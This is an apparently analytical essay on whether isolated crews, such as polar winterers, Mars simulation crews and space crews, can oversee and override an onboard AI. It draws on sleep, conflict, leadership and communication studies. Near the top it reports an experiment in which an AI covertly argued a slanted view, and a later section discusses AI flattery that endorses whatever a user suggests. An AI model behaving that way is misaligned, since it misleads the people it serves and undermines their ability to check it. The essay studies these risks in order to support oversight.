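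Four weeks of familiarity with the AI did not make people easy to influence covertly, which is mildly reassuring about one danger for a crew. If an AI had a slight slant that nobody noticed, its passing remarks might not add up over the months to a large change in what the crew believed.

The experiment is less reassuring about disputed diagnoses. Universal basic income seldom comes up in conversation, but the state of the ship would come up every day, and the AI would openly argue for its view as part of its job, so each dispute would be more like the single open conversation. The AI would also speak just before the crew decided. When an opening for the covert argument had come up within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect was 0.099 standard deviations, about three times the overall figure. Velez and colleagues caution that this comparison does not establish cause.

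The voters could also read the news and talk to people who had never used the chatbot. An isolated crew has fewer independent sources, and everyone aboard uses the same system. A shift too small to matter in one person could matter more if all four astronauts shifted in the same direction, because nobody would be left to notice it.

A questionnaire about trust might not reveal such a slant either. People whose chatbot argued covertly were slightly more likely to find it biased and less willing to keep using it, but they reported trusting it as much as other participants did. Asking a crew whether the AI seems to be pushing a view might therefore work better than asking whether they trust it.

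### Company, dependence and flattery

Crew members may also talk to the AI because they are lonely or have quarrelled with someone. An astronaut who comes to see it as a friend may find it harder to doubt its diagnosis. No trial has tested this directly, but some have measured whether people grow attached to chatbots and whether they benefit from the company.

People can come to feel close to an AI that is not designed to remember them. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a language model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. Some used a version that remembered their earlier conversations, some used one that had a summary of their answers to a personal questionnaire, and the rest used one that had no information about them. Changes in how close people felt to the AI, and in how competent and useful they thought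 it was, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. A crew might therefore come to see a purely technical assistant as something like a companion just from using it every day.

Talking to a chatbot may do little for loneliness. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants either talked to a companion chatbot or played word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. The chatbot made no significant difference to their loneliness, social health or relationships, but its users reported a stronger desire to connect with others on days 7 and 14. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), which puts the number of participants at 183, adds that users who wanted more connection tended to see the chatbot as more human. Those who saw it as more human reported larger effects on their dealings with people, but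 this correlation does not show that one caused the other.

Dependence is separate from loneliness, because a chatbot could leave someone just as lonely and still become hard to give up. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), another randomised trial, measured the two separately. Its dependence scale covers distress at being parted from the chatbot and the feeling of needing it. A long trial by Kirk and colleagues, which Akbulut and colleagues summarise, varied how strongly an AI sought a relationship with its users and found some effects on attachment. Giving the AI a memory of earlier conversations did not change people's social or emotional health, but made them more likely to regard the AI as a friend than as a tool.

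None of these studies of trust, persuasion or companionship involved an isolated crew. Their participants could see friends and stop using the AI when the session ended. An astronaut in a crew of four has only three other people for company, and may not get along with all of them. Isolation could make an AI companion more valuable and dependence on it more likely, but these trials can't show how large either effect would be.

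A chatbot's friendly manner can affect oversight even in a brief exchange. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, half of the participants used a chatbot that opened its answers with "Amazing question!" and used emojis and emotional language. When the chatbot was wrong, this version roughly doubled the odds that a given person would agree with it. It had no detectable effect on how often people checked elsewhere, so counting a crew's checks would not have revealed the problem. The finding needs repeating, because the effect on agreement was not significant across all answers, right and wrong, and people who used the friendly version did not get significantly fewer questions right.

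A flattering AI goes beyond being friendly and endorses whatever the user already thinks. Akbulut and colleagues cite work by Cheng and colleagues, who found that language models give more flattering personal advice than people do, and that such advice makes users less inclined to act considerately in a conflict. Ibrahim and colleagues found that repeated exposure to such flattery can leave people less satisfied with human company. On a spacecraft, the engineer and the commander might complain about each other to the same AI and both come away feeling justified. The next time the engineer doubted a diagnosis, speaking up would be harder and the commander would be less willing to listen.

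Flattery could also make the AI's technical advice unreliable. If the commander suggests a stuck valve and the AI agrees because the commander suggested it, the crew seems to have a second opinion but doesn't. An engineer who asks an hour later whether a sensor is faulty instead may find that the AI agrees just as readily. The two could discover the contradiction by comparing answers, but only if they were still talking to each other.

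## What polar winter crews show about fatigue, cliques and authority

Unlike the participants in those trust studies, winter crews at Antarctic stations are isolated, and researchers have followed some of them for months. At Concordia, a French-Italian station 1,000 km inland, the average temperature is −51°C and nobody can arrive or leave between February and November. A power plant failure would put everyone in danger. *Psychological Hibernation in Antarctica* (Sandal, van de Vijver and Smith, 2018) describes a typical winter crew of about 15, including scientists, technicians, a plumber, a cook and a doctor. Most members therefore cannot easily judge one another's work, and a leader at the station has to settle disputes about it.

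A polar station is an easier place to live than a spacecraft. People can breathe the air outside, and evacuation is sometimes possible. *American evacuated from US Antarctic base for emergency medical treatment* (ABC News, 2026) reports that a patient left McMurdo Station on 31 July, in the middle of winter, in an operation that officials called dangerous. Messages also reach home almost instantly. Concordia had only satellite telephone and restricted email when Sandal and colleagues collected their data, but winterers at Australian stations have since filled in monthly questionnaires online. A modern station crew can therefore usually ask someone outside a technical question, which a Mars crew in a hurry could not do.

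Researchers measured these crews' sleep, mood, conflicts and leadership. None of the crews was supervising an AI, so any link between the findings and the steps of an override is an inference.

### How many winterers struggle

Lawrence Palinkas and Peter Suedfeld reviewed the psychology of polar expeditions in *The Lancet* in 2008. According to USC's summary, *Polar Expeditions Take Toll on Mental Health*, most people enjoy the challenge, but as many as half may go through periods of depression, poor sleep, memory loss, anger or conflict with colleagues. About 5% have symptoms severe enough to need medication or therapy. *The Psychologist* gives a similar figure for psychiatric disorders at Antarctic stations, even though the people there had already passed demanding screening.

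If each crew member had an independent 5% chance of becoming that unwell, it would happen to at least one person in 19% of four-person crews and 37% of nine-person crews. The smaller crew is less likely to be affected, but if one member became unwell, it would lose a quarter of the people who could catch an AI's mistake.

Many winterers cope well enough to come back. *Winterover Statistics*, a count kept by a South Pole history site, lists 1,766 people in 2,207 winter places at the Pole from 1957 to 2025, so a fifth of the places went to someone who had wintered there before. Nine of the 27 people Sandal and colleagues studied had wintered in Antarctica before. People who return presumably had a tolerable first winter, which is good evidence that isolation need not harm a crew. Their presence also means the samples may be hardier than a crew of newcomers.

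### Sleep and the body clock

The largest study of winterers' body clocks, *The role of circadian phase in sleep and performance during Antarctic winter* (Sletten, Sullivan and colleagues, 2022), followed 51 of the 95 people who spent one of two winters at three Australian stations. Participants kept sleep diaries for about six months. For 48 hours each month, they also took memory tests and collected urine samples, which showed when their level of melatonin, a hormone the body produces at night, peaked.

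Their average sleep was typical. In their diaries they reported 7.2 hours a night, and 32% of them averaged less than seven hours, compared with 35% of American adults. But many individual nights were short, with less than seven hours of sleep on 41% of nights and less than six on 19%. The diaries may overstate their sleep, because the 23 participants who wore wrist monitors averaged only 6.5 hours by that measure.

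If four crew members each had an independent 19% chance of sleeping less than six hours, at least one would be short of sleep on 57% of mornings. All four would almost never be short of sleep at once, so by this measure fatigue would rarely disable the whole crew. But the chances would not be independent on a night of alarms, when the crew would most need someone rested.

Participants slept less when their sleep didn't match their body clock. Two-thirds of them sometimes slept at a time that missed their melatonin peak altogether. They then averaged 6.1 hours, compared with 7.3 when they slept through the peak, a difference of about 0.85 standard deviations. They also did worse on the memory tests during their biological night and when they had been awake longer. The melatonin peak came at 4:50 a.m. on average, so at a 3 a.m. alarm most people would be performing near their worst.

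Individual peaks ranged from 22:31 to 11:54, so some people would be less impaired than others at 03:00. Sletten and colleagues want expeditioners to have tools for tracking their body clocks so they can time their sleep better. The tracking data could also help a commander decide who should check the AI's diagnosis in the middle of the night.

The review *Sleep in Isolated, Confined, and Extreme (ICE)* compares results from several other stations, and they conflict. Steinach, Kohlberg and colleagues (2016) recorded movement during sleep over seven winters at the German Neumayer station. People slept less and woke more often as the year went on, they report in *Sleep Quality Changes during Overwintering at the German Antarctic Stations*. Thirteen men at Argentina's Belgrano II slept less in winter and took longer naps, according to *Sleep, napping and alertness during an overwintering mission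 at Belgrano II*. Seventeen people at China's Zhongshan station slept later than they had at home but for just as long.

Conditions may explain some of these differences. *Living on the edge*, a study based on 24 interviews with people from polar and simulated missions, found that the worst complaints about sleep came from Concordia, where the air is thin. Lighting also matters. *Chronic Artificial Blue-Enriched White Light Is an Effective Countermeasure* (Najjar, Wolf and colleagues, 2014) found that bluer indoor light counteracted delayed body clocks and the loss of performance in ten people at Concordia.

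Poor sleep would most directly affect a crew's ability to notice a problem and judge that the AI is wrong. The Berlin students who checked an aid more carefully at night had been awake for over 20 hours. The Australian winterers stayed awake for more than 18 hours in only 19% of their waking periods, so their tiredness was usually milder, but it came back week after week.

### Psychological hibernation

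Sandal and colleagues asked two Concordia crews, 27 people in all, to describe each month how they dealt with problems. The questionnaire covered four ways of coping: actively solving the problem, relaxing or finding a distraction, avoiding the problem, and telling oneself that things could be worse. The researchers expected that as the winter wore people down, they would solve fewer problems and avoid more.

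All four kinds of coping fell to a low around midwinter and partly recovered afterwards. The U-shaped pattern was strong, with effect sizes of 0.70 to 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. Positive feelings followed the same pattern less strongly (0.43), while negative feelings stayed low throughout. Self-rated sleep quality declined over the stay, but the effect was small (0.19).

Sandal and colleagues call this state psychological hibernation. They suggest that people save energy by engaging less with everything around them, and that this may be a healthy way to get through a long, monotonous winter. They also connect it with the "Antarctic stare", an older name for a mild absent-minded state in which people lose track of what is going on around them.

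A person in psychological hibernation might let the AI's mistakes through even if they trust it no more than before. They could miss an odd reading because their attention had wandered, or see it and not feel like pursuing it or speaking up.

The evidence for hibernation is thin, though. It consists entirely of self-reports from 27 people, and Sandal and colleagues acknowledge that some may have been reluctant to admit distress. The pattern could also have arisen because people had fewer problems to deal with in the quiet middle of winter, or grew tired of answering the same 47 questions.

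Sandal and colleagues cite a study of one Concordia crew that found no detectable decline in mental performance over the winter, and another Antarctic study that found a decline. These results are compatible with Sletten's, because a crew's average score can hold steady for months while its members still do badly at three in the morning. Neither kind of test shows how someone in psychological hibernation reacts to an emergency, a question that Sandal and colleagues leave to future research. A station could find out by holding the same unannounced drill in midwinter and again in spring.

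### The disputed third quarter

Bechtel and Berning proposed in 1991 that morale dips in the third quarter of any period of isolation, however long, because people realise they are only halfway through. If they were right, a crew could plan for the dip and check its AI more thoroughly during those weeks.

The Concordia results fit the third-quarter pattern only loosely, although they are often taken as an example of it and Sandal and colleagues themselves equate the midwinter low with the third quarter. The crews stayed from early February until November, so midwinter came at about the halfway point, and most scores were already tending upwards from June. Darkness could also explain a midwinter low, regardless of how far through the stay it came. *Circadian Levels of Serum Melatonin and Cortisol*, another study of a year in Antarctica, found higher average depression and anxiety scores in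 midwinter than in summer, but comparing two seasons cannot separate the effect of darkness from that of elapsed time either.

Sletten and colleagues looked for a third-quarter dip and found none. Tension and anger rose after the second month and stayed up, and conflict peaked in the last month surveyed. The 17 people who had already been at the station all summer reported worse mood and more fatigue than the 14 who had arrived for the winter, which suggests that time spent at the station matters more than darkness.

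*Independent and joint trajectories of depression and anxiety symptoms*, a study of Chinese sailors on a long voyage, claims to support the third-quarter effect. But in more than 70% of the sailors, symptoms rose during the first half of the voyage and eased during the second, so their morale was lowest at the middle. *Human social isolation and stress*, a systematic review, concludes that the effect's existence is still controversial.

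On this evidence, a crew has no good reason to plan to be extra vigilant in the third quarter. It would do better to measure its mood and its checking of the AI every month and respond to what it finds, especially since the Australian crews quarrelled most near the end of their stay.

### Conflict, cliques and informal leaders

The clearest changes in Sletten's data were in how people got on with one another.

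| Share of winterers | April | September | Change in average score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least moderate cohesion | 96% | 58% | −1.1 |
| At least moderate conflict over relationships | 30% | 73% | +0.8 |
| At least moderate conflict over ways of working | 11% | 54% | +0.9 |
| Above the study's cut-off for depression | 4% | 22% | +0.3 |

The last column is calculated from the published averages. About ten more people answered in September than in April, so some of the change may reflect who responded. The rise in depression, from one person out of 25 in April to eight out of 36 in September, is the least certain because the numbers are small and the average showed no significant trend. The changes in cohesion and conflict were significant.

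Rising conflict would probably make it harder to speak up, which would mean a higher *s* in the dissent model. An engineer who has argued with the commander about chores all winter may not want another argument about a sensor. But conflict over ways of working may also mean that people are still willing to object, and a crew with none of it may have stopped testing its assumptions. Sletten and colleagues also measured how far teammates exchange help and ideas, and found no significant change over the winter. Crews whose members liked each other less seem to have kept working together much as before.

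For *The Evolution of Networks in Extreme and Isolated Environment*, Jeffrey Johnson, James Boster and Lawrence Palinkas studied crews at the Amundsen-Scott South Pole Station over three winters, each with 8.5 months of complete isolation. To map who talked to whom, which questionnaires about conflict don't show, they recorded whom people spent time with and whom they asked for advice. They also recorded the informal roles people played, whatever their job titles. These included instrumental leaders, whom others look to for getting the work done, and expressive leaders, who keep up morale and smooth over quarrels.

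Some crews held together as a single group, with a core of well-connected people and others around the edge. Other crews split into cliques. The crews that held together tended to agree on who filled the important informal roles, particularly expressive leader. Cliques tended to form where people did not agree on who the instrumental leader was.

Three winters is a small sample, and the cause could run in either direction. Disagreement about who leads might split a crew, or a crew that has already split might choose a different leader in each clique. Recording the roles in the first weeks, before cliques form, would help to separate these explanations. The surroundings alone cannot account for the differences, because Johnson, Palinkas and Boster, in *Informal Social Roles and the Evolution and Stability of Social Networks*, draw on stations of several nations and start from the fact that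 different groups form in similar environments. Cantisani, Schmutz and colleagues (2026), in *Social interactions in isolated, confined, and extreme environments*, have since studied Antarctic winter teams with wearable sensors, which do not depend on people remembering or admitting whom they avoid.

Cliques would threaten the step at which a crew has to agree. A crew of nine has 36 pairs of people who can compare notes, but only 16 if it splits into groups of four and five that barely speak to each other. A fact known to one group may then never reach the other. The hidden-profile experiments found that groups often neglect facts only some members know, even when everyone is in the same room. But a split could also help, because people in one clique have less reason to go along with the other and may be more willing to say the AI is wrong when everyone else believes it.

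Another difficulty arises when the informal leader is not the official one. Suppose most of a crew takes technical guidance from an experienced mechanic, but only the station leader may order the generator shut down. If the mechanic doubts the AI and the leader accepts its advice, the crew has to choose which of them to follow. Agreement would take longer, and the override could come too late. A leader who knew how much the crew trusted the mechanic could avoid this by asking for the mechanic's opinion first. If one person held both kinds of authority, the crew would act faster, but nobody of equal standing could contradict that person's mistakes.

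### The call for help from SANAE IV

A 2025 dispute at South Africa's SANAE IV station shows what an appeal to the outside world can achieve when nobody can leave. Nine people were due to spend about 13 months there, more than 4,000 km from South Africa. On 27 February, the government learned that one of them had allegedly assaulted another. A government spokesperson told the BBC that the trigger was a weather-dependent task the team leader wanted done, which required a schedule change (BBC's *Scientists at Antarctic base rocked by alleged assault*).

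The alleged victim was the team leader. According to ABC News' *Fear at isolated Antarctica base as man accused of attacking colleague, threats*, a team member emailed the authorities to plead for help, describing an alleged death threat and writing "I remain deeply concerned about my own safety". South Africa's *Sunday Times* obtained the email and made the matter public in mid-March, more than two weeks after the government first heard of the assault. Press accounts differ on whether the email was sent in February or March.

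According to Sunday Independent's *SA not removing Antarctic base member accused of assault* (2025), the email's author also said that concerns about the man had come up while he could still have gone home by ship. The department responsible for the station denied this in its statement, *Forestry, Fisheries and the Environment on Sunday Times article related to Antarctica*, saying that all was in order when the ship left on 1 February and that it would have replaced anyone whose conduct required it. Everyone in the team had passed psychological screening.

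The department had professionals mediate remotely almost every day. The accused man had further psychological evaluation, wrote an apology to the victim and agreed to follow the professionals' recommendations. The department also opened a disciplinary process over the alleged assault and investigated a complaint of sexual harassment. The disciplinary process was still under way on 25 March, according to *SA-Antarctica saga* (Modise, 2025).

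The authorities did not remove anyone. A ship from Cape Town needed about ten days to reach Antarctica. Sources told the BBC that South Africa had access to an ice-capable ship and aircraft, though a rescue would have faced the cold and possible high winds. According to the South African National Antarctic Programme (SANAP), the ship carrying the next team left Cape Town on 24 December 2025. That was 300 days after the department first heard of the assault. SANAP's latest recruitment notice, *Marion Island 2027–2028 Overwintering Team*, warns SANAE IV applicants that they will have "no option to return" before the end of a 14-month stay.

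The crew could send a message from the station at once and get advice within days, but nobody outside could separate people who were feuding. For a disputed AI diagnosis, advice might be enough. An engineer at home could look at the same sensor readings and say within the hour that the AI was wrong. The crew would still have to accept that verdict and act on it, and people in the middle of a feud might not.

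The appeal also depended on a crew member being able to write to the authorities directly. An official route through the team leader would have worked less well, because the leader was a party to the dispute. A junior astronaut who thinks the commander is wrong to follow an AI would need a private channel for the same reason.

The case also suggests that leaders can have reason to fear their crews, although people usually assume that junior members fear their superiors. If the allegation is accurate, a leader was harmed after asking for an unpopular change of plan. AI planners also produce unpopular changes, and a leader who expects trouble might override a sound schedule to keep the peace, or keep a bad one because the crew has already reluctantly accepted it.

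One dispute that reached the newspapers isn't evidence of how often such disputes happen. The BBC calls incidents in Antarctica rare, although ABC News reports that in 2017 a researcher on South Africa's Marion Island attacked a colleague's room with an axe. Harassment may be much more common than violence. A 2022 report published by the US National Science Foundation found that 59% of women in the American programme had experienced harassment or assault while in Antarctica. Someone being harassed by a senior colleague has a strong reason to avoid confronting that person about anything, including an AI's mistake.

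On a Mars mission, the communication delay would matter less for an appeal about a crewmate than for an urgent technical question. Mediators could exchange recorded messages with the crew, though they could not talk live.

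## What simulated space missions show about crews cut off from control

Simulated space missions include a communication delay, which polar stations lack. A crew lives in a sealed habitat on Earth and follows a flight plan, and the control team holds back each message for as long as a radio signal would take to arrive. Of the four main programmes, Mars-500 and SIRIUS used the same chambers in Moscow, and NASA runs HERA and CHAPEA at its Johnson Space Center in Houston.

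| Simulation | Crew | Length | Communication delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars-500 (2010–11) | Six men | 520 days | Days 54 to 470, of varying length |
| SIRIUS-19 (2019) | Three women, three men | 120 days | 5 minutes each way, days 11 to 108 |
| SIRIUS-21 (2021–22) | Three women, three men | 240 days | 5 minutes each way, days 8 to 236 |
| HERA (several crews a campaign) | Four | 45 days, earlier 30 | Up to 5 minutes each way, for part of the mission |
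| CHAPEA 2 (2025–26) | Four | 378 days | Up to about 23 minutes each way, and a two-week blackout |

CHAPEA's first crew entered its habitat on 25 June 2023 and stayed just over a year, according to SciTechDaily. The second crew came out on 31 October 2026. Its members had no windows or live calls home throughout their stay (Loggins, 2026, *CHAPEA Mission 2 Crew Reflects After 378 Days on Simulated Mars*). They shared 1,700 square feet, or about 158 square metres (Kluger, 2026, *Astronauts Just Finished a Year-Long Mars Habitat Simulation*).

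Researchers have measured how these crews talked, slept, solved problems and shared leadership. HERA crews have also tried a virtual assistant and scheduling software, but in separate trials, so any conclusion from the other studies about supervising an AI is again an inference.

### Contact with control

A crew that becomes detached from the people directing it should contact them less often. In *External Communication of Autonomous Crews Under Simulation of Interplanetary Missions*, Supolkina, Yusupova and colleagues (2021) counted the calls and messages between the SIRIUS-19 crew and control, leaving out private ones. In the first ten days and the last ten, the two sides could talk by phone without delay. They held 320 calls in the first period, lasting 11 hours in all, and 34 in the last, lasting 77 minutes. The average call took a little over two minutes in both periods. Communication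 delay can't have directly caused the drop in calls, since neither period had one by phone, but three months of living with a delay may have changed the crew's habits.

The crew's video messages fell from 200 in the first week to between 115 and 120 a week at the end. These included routine planning reports, which each member recorded every morning and evening. If nobody skipped one, the reports made up 84 messages a week, and the rest fell much more steeply, from 116 to about 34. Supolkina and colleagues also sorted the crew's statements into more than 20 categories and found that mentions of problems, requests and time became rarer. Contact increased only around the simulated Moon landing, in weeks nine and ten.

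Something similar had happened in Mars-500. Supolkina and colleagues report that the crew told control less and less about its needs and problems and made more decisions on its own, which sometimes left control without the information it needed to help. After a simulated loss of all communication, both sides became less satisfied with their exchanges and began to act on assumptions about each other.

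A control team that has heard little from a crew for weeks would struggle to settle a dispute over an AI's diagnosis. It might not know that a sensor had been erratic for months or that the crew had stopped checking it. Contact rose sharply at both landings, which suggests that crews still call when they know something important is happening. But an AI's mistake may look like a routine fault at first, and a detached crew would have little reason to mention it.

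Supolkina and colleagues attribute part of the silence to crews needing less help. New crews have many questions, but after a few months they know the equipment. A simulated mission also involves more standard tasks and less technical maintenance than a real one, so its crew needs specialists less. The counts don't show whether a crew stopped asking for help because it no longer needed any. Researchers could test this by planting a fault the crew could not fix alone and measuring how long the crew took to report it.

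Surveys offer some evidence of a real change in attitude. Bell, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Social support from different sources and its relationship with stress*, asked HERA and SIRIUS crew members to rate the support they were getting on a scale from 6 to 42. Among the 44 people who rated each source separately, ratings of support from the organisation running the mission fell by about 3.2 points per 100 days, after allowing for the communication delay. Ratings of support from crewmates fell by about 1.4 points. These changes are small, and 32 of the 44 people stayed for only 45 days, so the estimates for longer stays depend on two SIRIUS crews.

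The decline wasn't steady either. In SIRIUS-21, ratings of the organisation rose around day 80, and Bell and colleagues suggest this was because control had just fixed a computer server the crew had complained about. If so, useful answers may do more to keep a crew in touch than reminders to report. Bell and colleagues also cite earlier research in which commanders' written reports got shorter but their audio logs did not, so counting only one channel can make a crew look more withdrawn than it is.

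### Groupthink and speaking up

Supolkina and colleagues, citing Janis, warn that detachment can lead to groupthink, but their study did not measure whether the crew ignored warnings, considered fewer options or made worse decisions. A crew may still make good decisions on its own.

In SIRIUS-19, an index of cohesion based on whom people preferred to work with rose from 0.56 on day 18 to 0.67 on day 36 and stayed there. The same index for leisure fell from 0.78 to 0.56 after the landing, for which the crew had split up. Judging by the pooled experiments on groupthink, the crew was moving towards the safer kind of cohesion, which is based more on the task than on liking each other.

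The crew members also came to describe one another as more like themselves, and their styles of communication converged. This may matter more for oversight than cohesion does, because people who have grown alike may miss the same things. That would raise *b* in the model of shared blind spots, but nobody tested whether these six shared more blind spots over time.

The study also found that crew members with moderate anxiety passed on about twice as much information as those with low anxiety, but made no requests, criticisms or constructive proposals. An anxious engineer might therefore report that a reading looks odd and leave others to conclude that the AI is wrong. The comparison included very few people, and the selectors had already excluded anyone highly anxious.

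Speaking up may also get harder with time. In *Human Factors and Behavioral Performance Exploration Measures in Human Exploration Research Analog*, Bell, Dev and colleagues (2023) tracked psychological safety, the belief that one can disagree or admit a mistake without being punished. It fell throughout the 240-day SIRIUS-21 mission. In the 45-day HERA missions, the crews differed from one another more than a common trend would suggest. A single long mission can't show whether the fall came from the length of the stay or from those six people, so the researchers want more long missions. If length is the cause, junior crew members on a mission to Mars would be least willing to object during its most difficult phase.

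### What crews gain from autonomy

Other studies suggest that crews like being left alone. In *Team performance in space crews*, Larson, Wojcik and colleagues summarise an experiment by Kanas and colleagues during a 105-day pilot mission for Mars-500. For the first ten weeks, mission control gave the six-man crew daily instructions. For the last five, the crew largely ran their own schedule and messages were delayed. The crew's mood improved and they felt more self-directed, while the controllers reported more anxiety and confusion.

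The four Russians performed better at their work with more autonomy and the two other Europeans performed worse, but this comparison depends on only two non-Russians. The period of autonomy also came last, when the men could look forward to going home, so the timing may have lifted their mood as much as the autonomy did.

On the International Space Station, delay had the opposite effect on mood. Researchers imposed a 50-second delay each way on a crew of three for parts of a 166-day mission. The astronauts' well-being and the quality of communication both declined, and Larson and colleagues also report signs of less efficient work and more stress. The Moscow crew may have fared better because it gained control over its schedule along with the delay, whereas a delay alone only makes people wait. If that is right, a crew that needed permission from Earth to override an AI would suffer the harms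 of isolation without gaining control, its main benefit.

In weekly questionnaires, the Mars-500 crew reported 41 conflicts with mission control and eight with one another (Basner, Dinges and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission*). Of the 41, 23 came before the 30 days around the simulated Mars landing and 12 came after, leaving six for the landing period, about twice the earlier monthly rate. Basner and colleagues think more autonomy might reduce such conflicts. However, conflict and contact with mission control both peaked around the landing and declined afterwards, so the crew may have quarrelled less with control simply because it talked to control less.

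The CHAPEA 2 crew had complete autonomy for two weeks during a simulated blackout, in which the Sun blocked all signals between Earth and Mars. In NASA's *CHAPEA 2* (2026), a podcast with recordings from inside the habitat, the flight engineer says the blackout "hasn't been terrible" because the crew could follow its own schedule. The crew became more cautious. It gave up spacewalks, kept up its emergency training, and let rubbish pile up in the airlock. When a pump in the plant-growing system failed, two members replaced it with a spare. The medical officer says that in ordinary weeks the crew seldom had to decide something before mission control could answer, because it usually asked in advance.

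When the blackout ended, the crew still could not immediately appeal to anyone outside, because two weeks of data and personal messages had built up on both sides. The link was so slow that one family's birthday video could block it for hours. The crew scheduled the most important data to go first. An appeal about an AI's diagnosis would need a reserved place at the front of that queue.

The crew had no internet connection or chatbot, and its science officer said access to AI was worth developing for Mars. The commander had written a program that read out messages from control and the status of the link, but such a program needs little supervision. NASA put the first CHAPEA crew through the same blackout so that it could combine the data from both missions. Debriefs of the second crew were due to last two weeks, according to Jspace News' *NASA's second yearlong simulated Mars mission ends*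 (2026). By early December 2026, no findings on autonomy or onboard software from either mission appeared to be public.

### Routine work and hard thinking

A crew can get better at its daily work while getting worse at solving problems. Larson and colleagues tested four HERA crews on 30-day missions. On 18 days, each crew flew a simulated vehicle to an asteroid and collected samples. On days 11, 16 and 30, it also did three tasks around a table.

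- **Creativity:** thinking of new uses for a brick, a paperclip or a rubber band.
- **Problem solving:** ranking 15 items by their value for survival, first alone and then together, with experts' rankings as the correct answer.
- **Ethical judgment:** discussing a dilemma, such as who should get a place in a lifeboat.

Performance in the vehicle generally rose or stayed high, and the ethical discussions remained about as good as before. Creativity fell steeply in all four crews between day 16 and day 30. Problem solving fell in all four between day 11 and day 16, then rose in two and fell further in the other two. A crew's ranking differed from the experts' by 1.6 places per item in the best session and by 4.4 in the worst.

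Judging an AI's diagnosis of an unfamiliar fault is more like the survival task than like flying the vehicle, because crew members have to pool what they know to find a correct answer. These results give control some reason to doubt that a crew is fit to catch the AI's mistakes just because it completes its tasks more smoothly every week.

These findings are far from proof, though. Larson and colleagues describe four crews without testing whether the changes exceed chance. The crews practised with the vehicle 18 times but did each table task only three times, which could explain why only the vehicle scores improved. Distraction could explain both declines, since the crew had its longest delay and reached the asteroid on day 16, and was about to go home on day 30. If every crew did the Moon, desert and winter wilderness ranking tasks in the same order, differences in difficulty could also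 explain changes in those scores.

Larson and colleagues expect the declines seen within 30 days to grow on longer missions, such as one lasting three years. The problem-solving scores don't clearly support this, since half the crews had begun to recover. The rankings that people made alone could help explain the declines. If the individual rankings stayed good while the joint rankings got worse, crews were failing to use their members' knowledge in discussion rather than thinking less well individually.

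### One man's insomnia

The Mars-500 crew averaged 7.4 hours of sleep a day and slept more as the mission went on, but one man developed insomnia that got worse over the 17 months, and he averaged 6.5 hours. Each week, all six men took a three-minute alertness test, once in the morning and once in the evening, in which they pressed a button as soon as a counter appeared on a screen. The man with insomnia had 64% of the crew's lapses, about nine times the average for the other five, and 48% of its false starts.

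For a year and a half, five of the six men stayed alert enough to check an AI's output, but the sixth man's alertness declined, and he would have been the wrong person to do it alone. A crew average would have hidden his decline. Asking the men how tired they felt would not have identified him either, because he rated his tiredness at 42 on a scale from 0 to 100, and so did a crewmate who showed no such decline. His ratings of his sleep quality were a better clue, and the alertness test was better still because it measured what he could do.

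Two other men drifted away from the crew's timetable. One took long naps and slept less at night, and the other lived on a day of about 25 hours. For 20% of the mission, at least one of these two was asleep while the rest were awake, or awake while the rest were asleep. An odd schedule can help oversight by putting a rested person on duty at three in the morning, but it also leaves less time for the whole crew to talk. When Basner and colleagues asked each man afterwards which two crewmates he had talked to most, nobody named the man who took naps and only one person named the man with insomnia.

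HERA's fourth campaign limited five crews of four to five hours of sleep a night from Monday to Friday and eight at weekends, an average of 5.9, for 45 days. In the 2025 study by Bell and colleagues, stress was highest in this campaign and in SIRIUS-21. The study does not cover how well the tired crews performed, so it does not show whether the extra care that students took after a night awake can last for weeks.

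The people who answer an appeal may be tired too. *Sleep in Isolated, Confined, and Extreme (ICE)*, a review, reports that during the 105-day pilot mission both the crew and the controllers slept too little on days with a night shift, and that the lost sleep affected their thinking. Mission control works in shifts, which protects against fatigue, but a small company running a remote site may have only one person on call.

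### Who decides

Every HERA crew has a commander, but the crew doesn't always treat that person as its leader. Lungeanu, DeChurch and colleagues (2025), in *Leading the Crew to Mars*, studied whom the members of 13 crews saw as leaders at different points in their missions. The commander was the most likely to be seen as a leader. Every crew had periods with a clear hierarchy and periods when several people shared leadership. Five crews also went through a fragmented period, when the members did not recognise any one person as leader. Fragmentation was most likely in the last quarter of the mission.

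Each of these arrangements would affect a different step of an override. Shared leadership should make it easier for a junior member to say that the AI is wrong, because contradicting one of several leaders is less of a challenge to authority. A clear hierarchy lets someone end the argument in time to act. In a fragmented crew, people may be able to object freely, but with nobody able to settle the matter. If crews do tend to fragment late in a mission, they would do well to agree on who has the final say about the AI early, while they still accept somebody's authority.

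The habitat may influence who leads. Shared leadership was most common in the campaign for which NASA had removed the interior walls, so that people saw more of one another. But Lungeanu and colleagues compared different crews in different campaigns, so the walls may not have been the reason.

With only two people, rank may count for little. *Team Effectiveness and Person-Environment Adaptation in an Analog Lunar Habitat* (Kjærgaard, Leon and Chterev, 2022) describes a crew of two young Danish architects who spent 60 days in northern Greenland in a folding lunar habitat they had designed. One wrote in the first week that they disagreed "all the time" and over every decision. Their rule was that whoever was responsible for a task had the final say, but they did not always agree on who that was. Both rated the clarity of their roles low. In the fourth week, they had a serious argument about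 filming, which ended after one spent ten minutes alone in the airlock.

Kjærgaard and colleagues conclude that authority tends to level out when two people live together for a long time, and that this often harms their work. The evidence for the leveling is stronger than the evidence for the harm. The men's scores on tests of memory and reasoning mostly rose during the stay, they finished their mission, and they reported that long discussions usually led to a solution. Neither recorded a worry about the effectiveness or safety of a decision he had made that day. This may be because constant argument improved their decisions, or because each man was too sure of his own.

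An emergency leaves no time for long discussions, and in a crew of two every disagreement is a tie. The pair might let the AI break it, as groups did in the chatroom experiment. One of the architects said afterwards that they should have defined their areas of responsibility before leaving. A pair with an AI could also agree before leaving who may overrule it.

### Volunteers behind an unlocked door

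Ellen Ellis, CHAPEA 2's medical officer, described her year as "living in captivity of our own free will" (The Straits Times, *Crew from NASA's simulated Mars mission emerges after 378 days in isolation*, 2026). Volunteers in a simulation can go home. All six men in Mars-500 stayed to the end, but someone left SIRIUS-21 early. In an earlier Moscow simulation, a participant walked out on day 63, probably because of a conflict at a New Year's party. A real crew would have had to keep living with that person and the conflict. The simulations therefore probably understate how hard it is to oppose a crewmate who can't leave.

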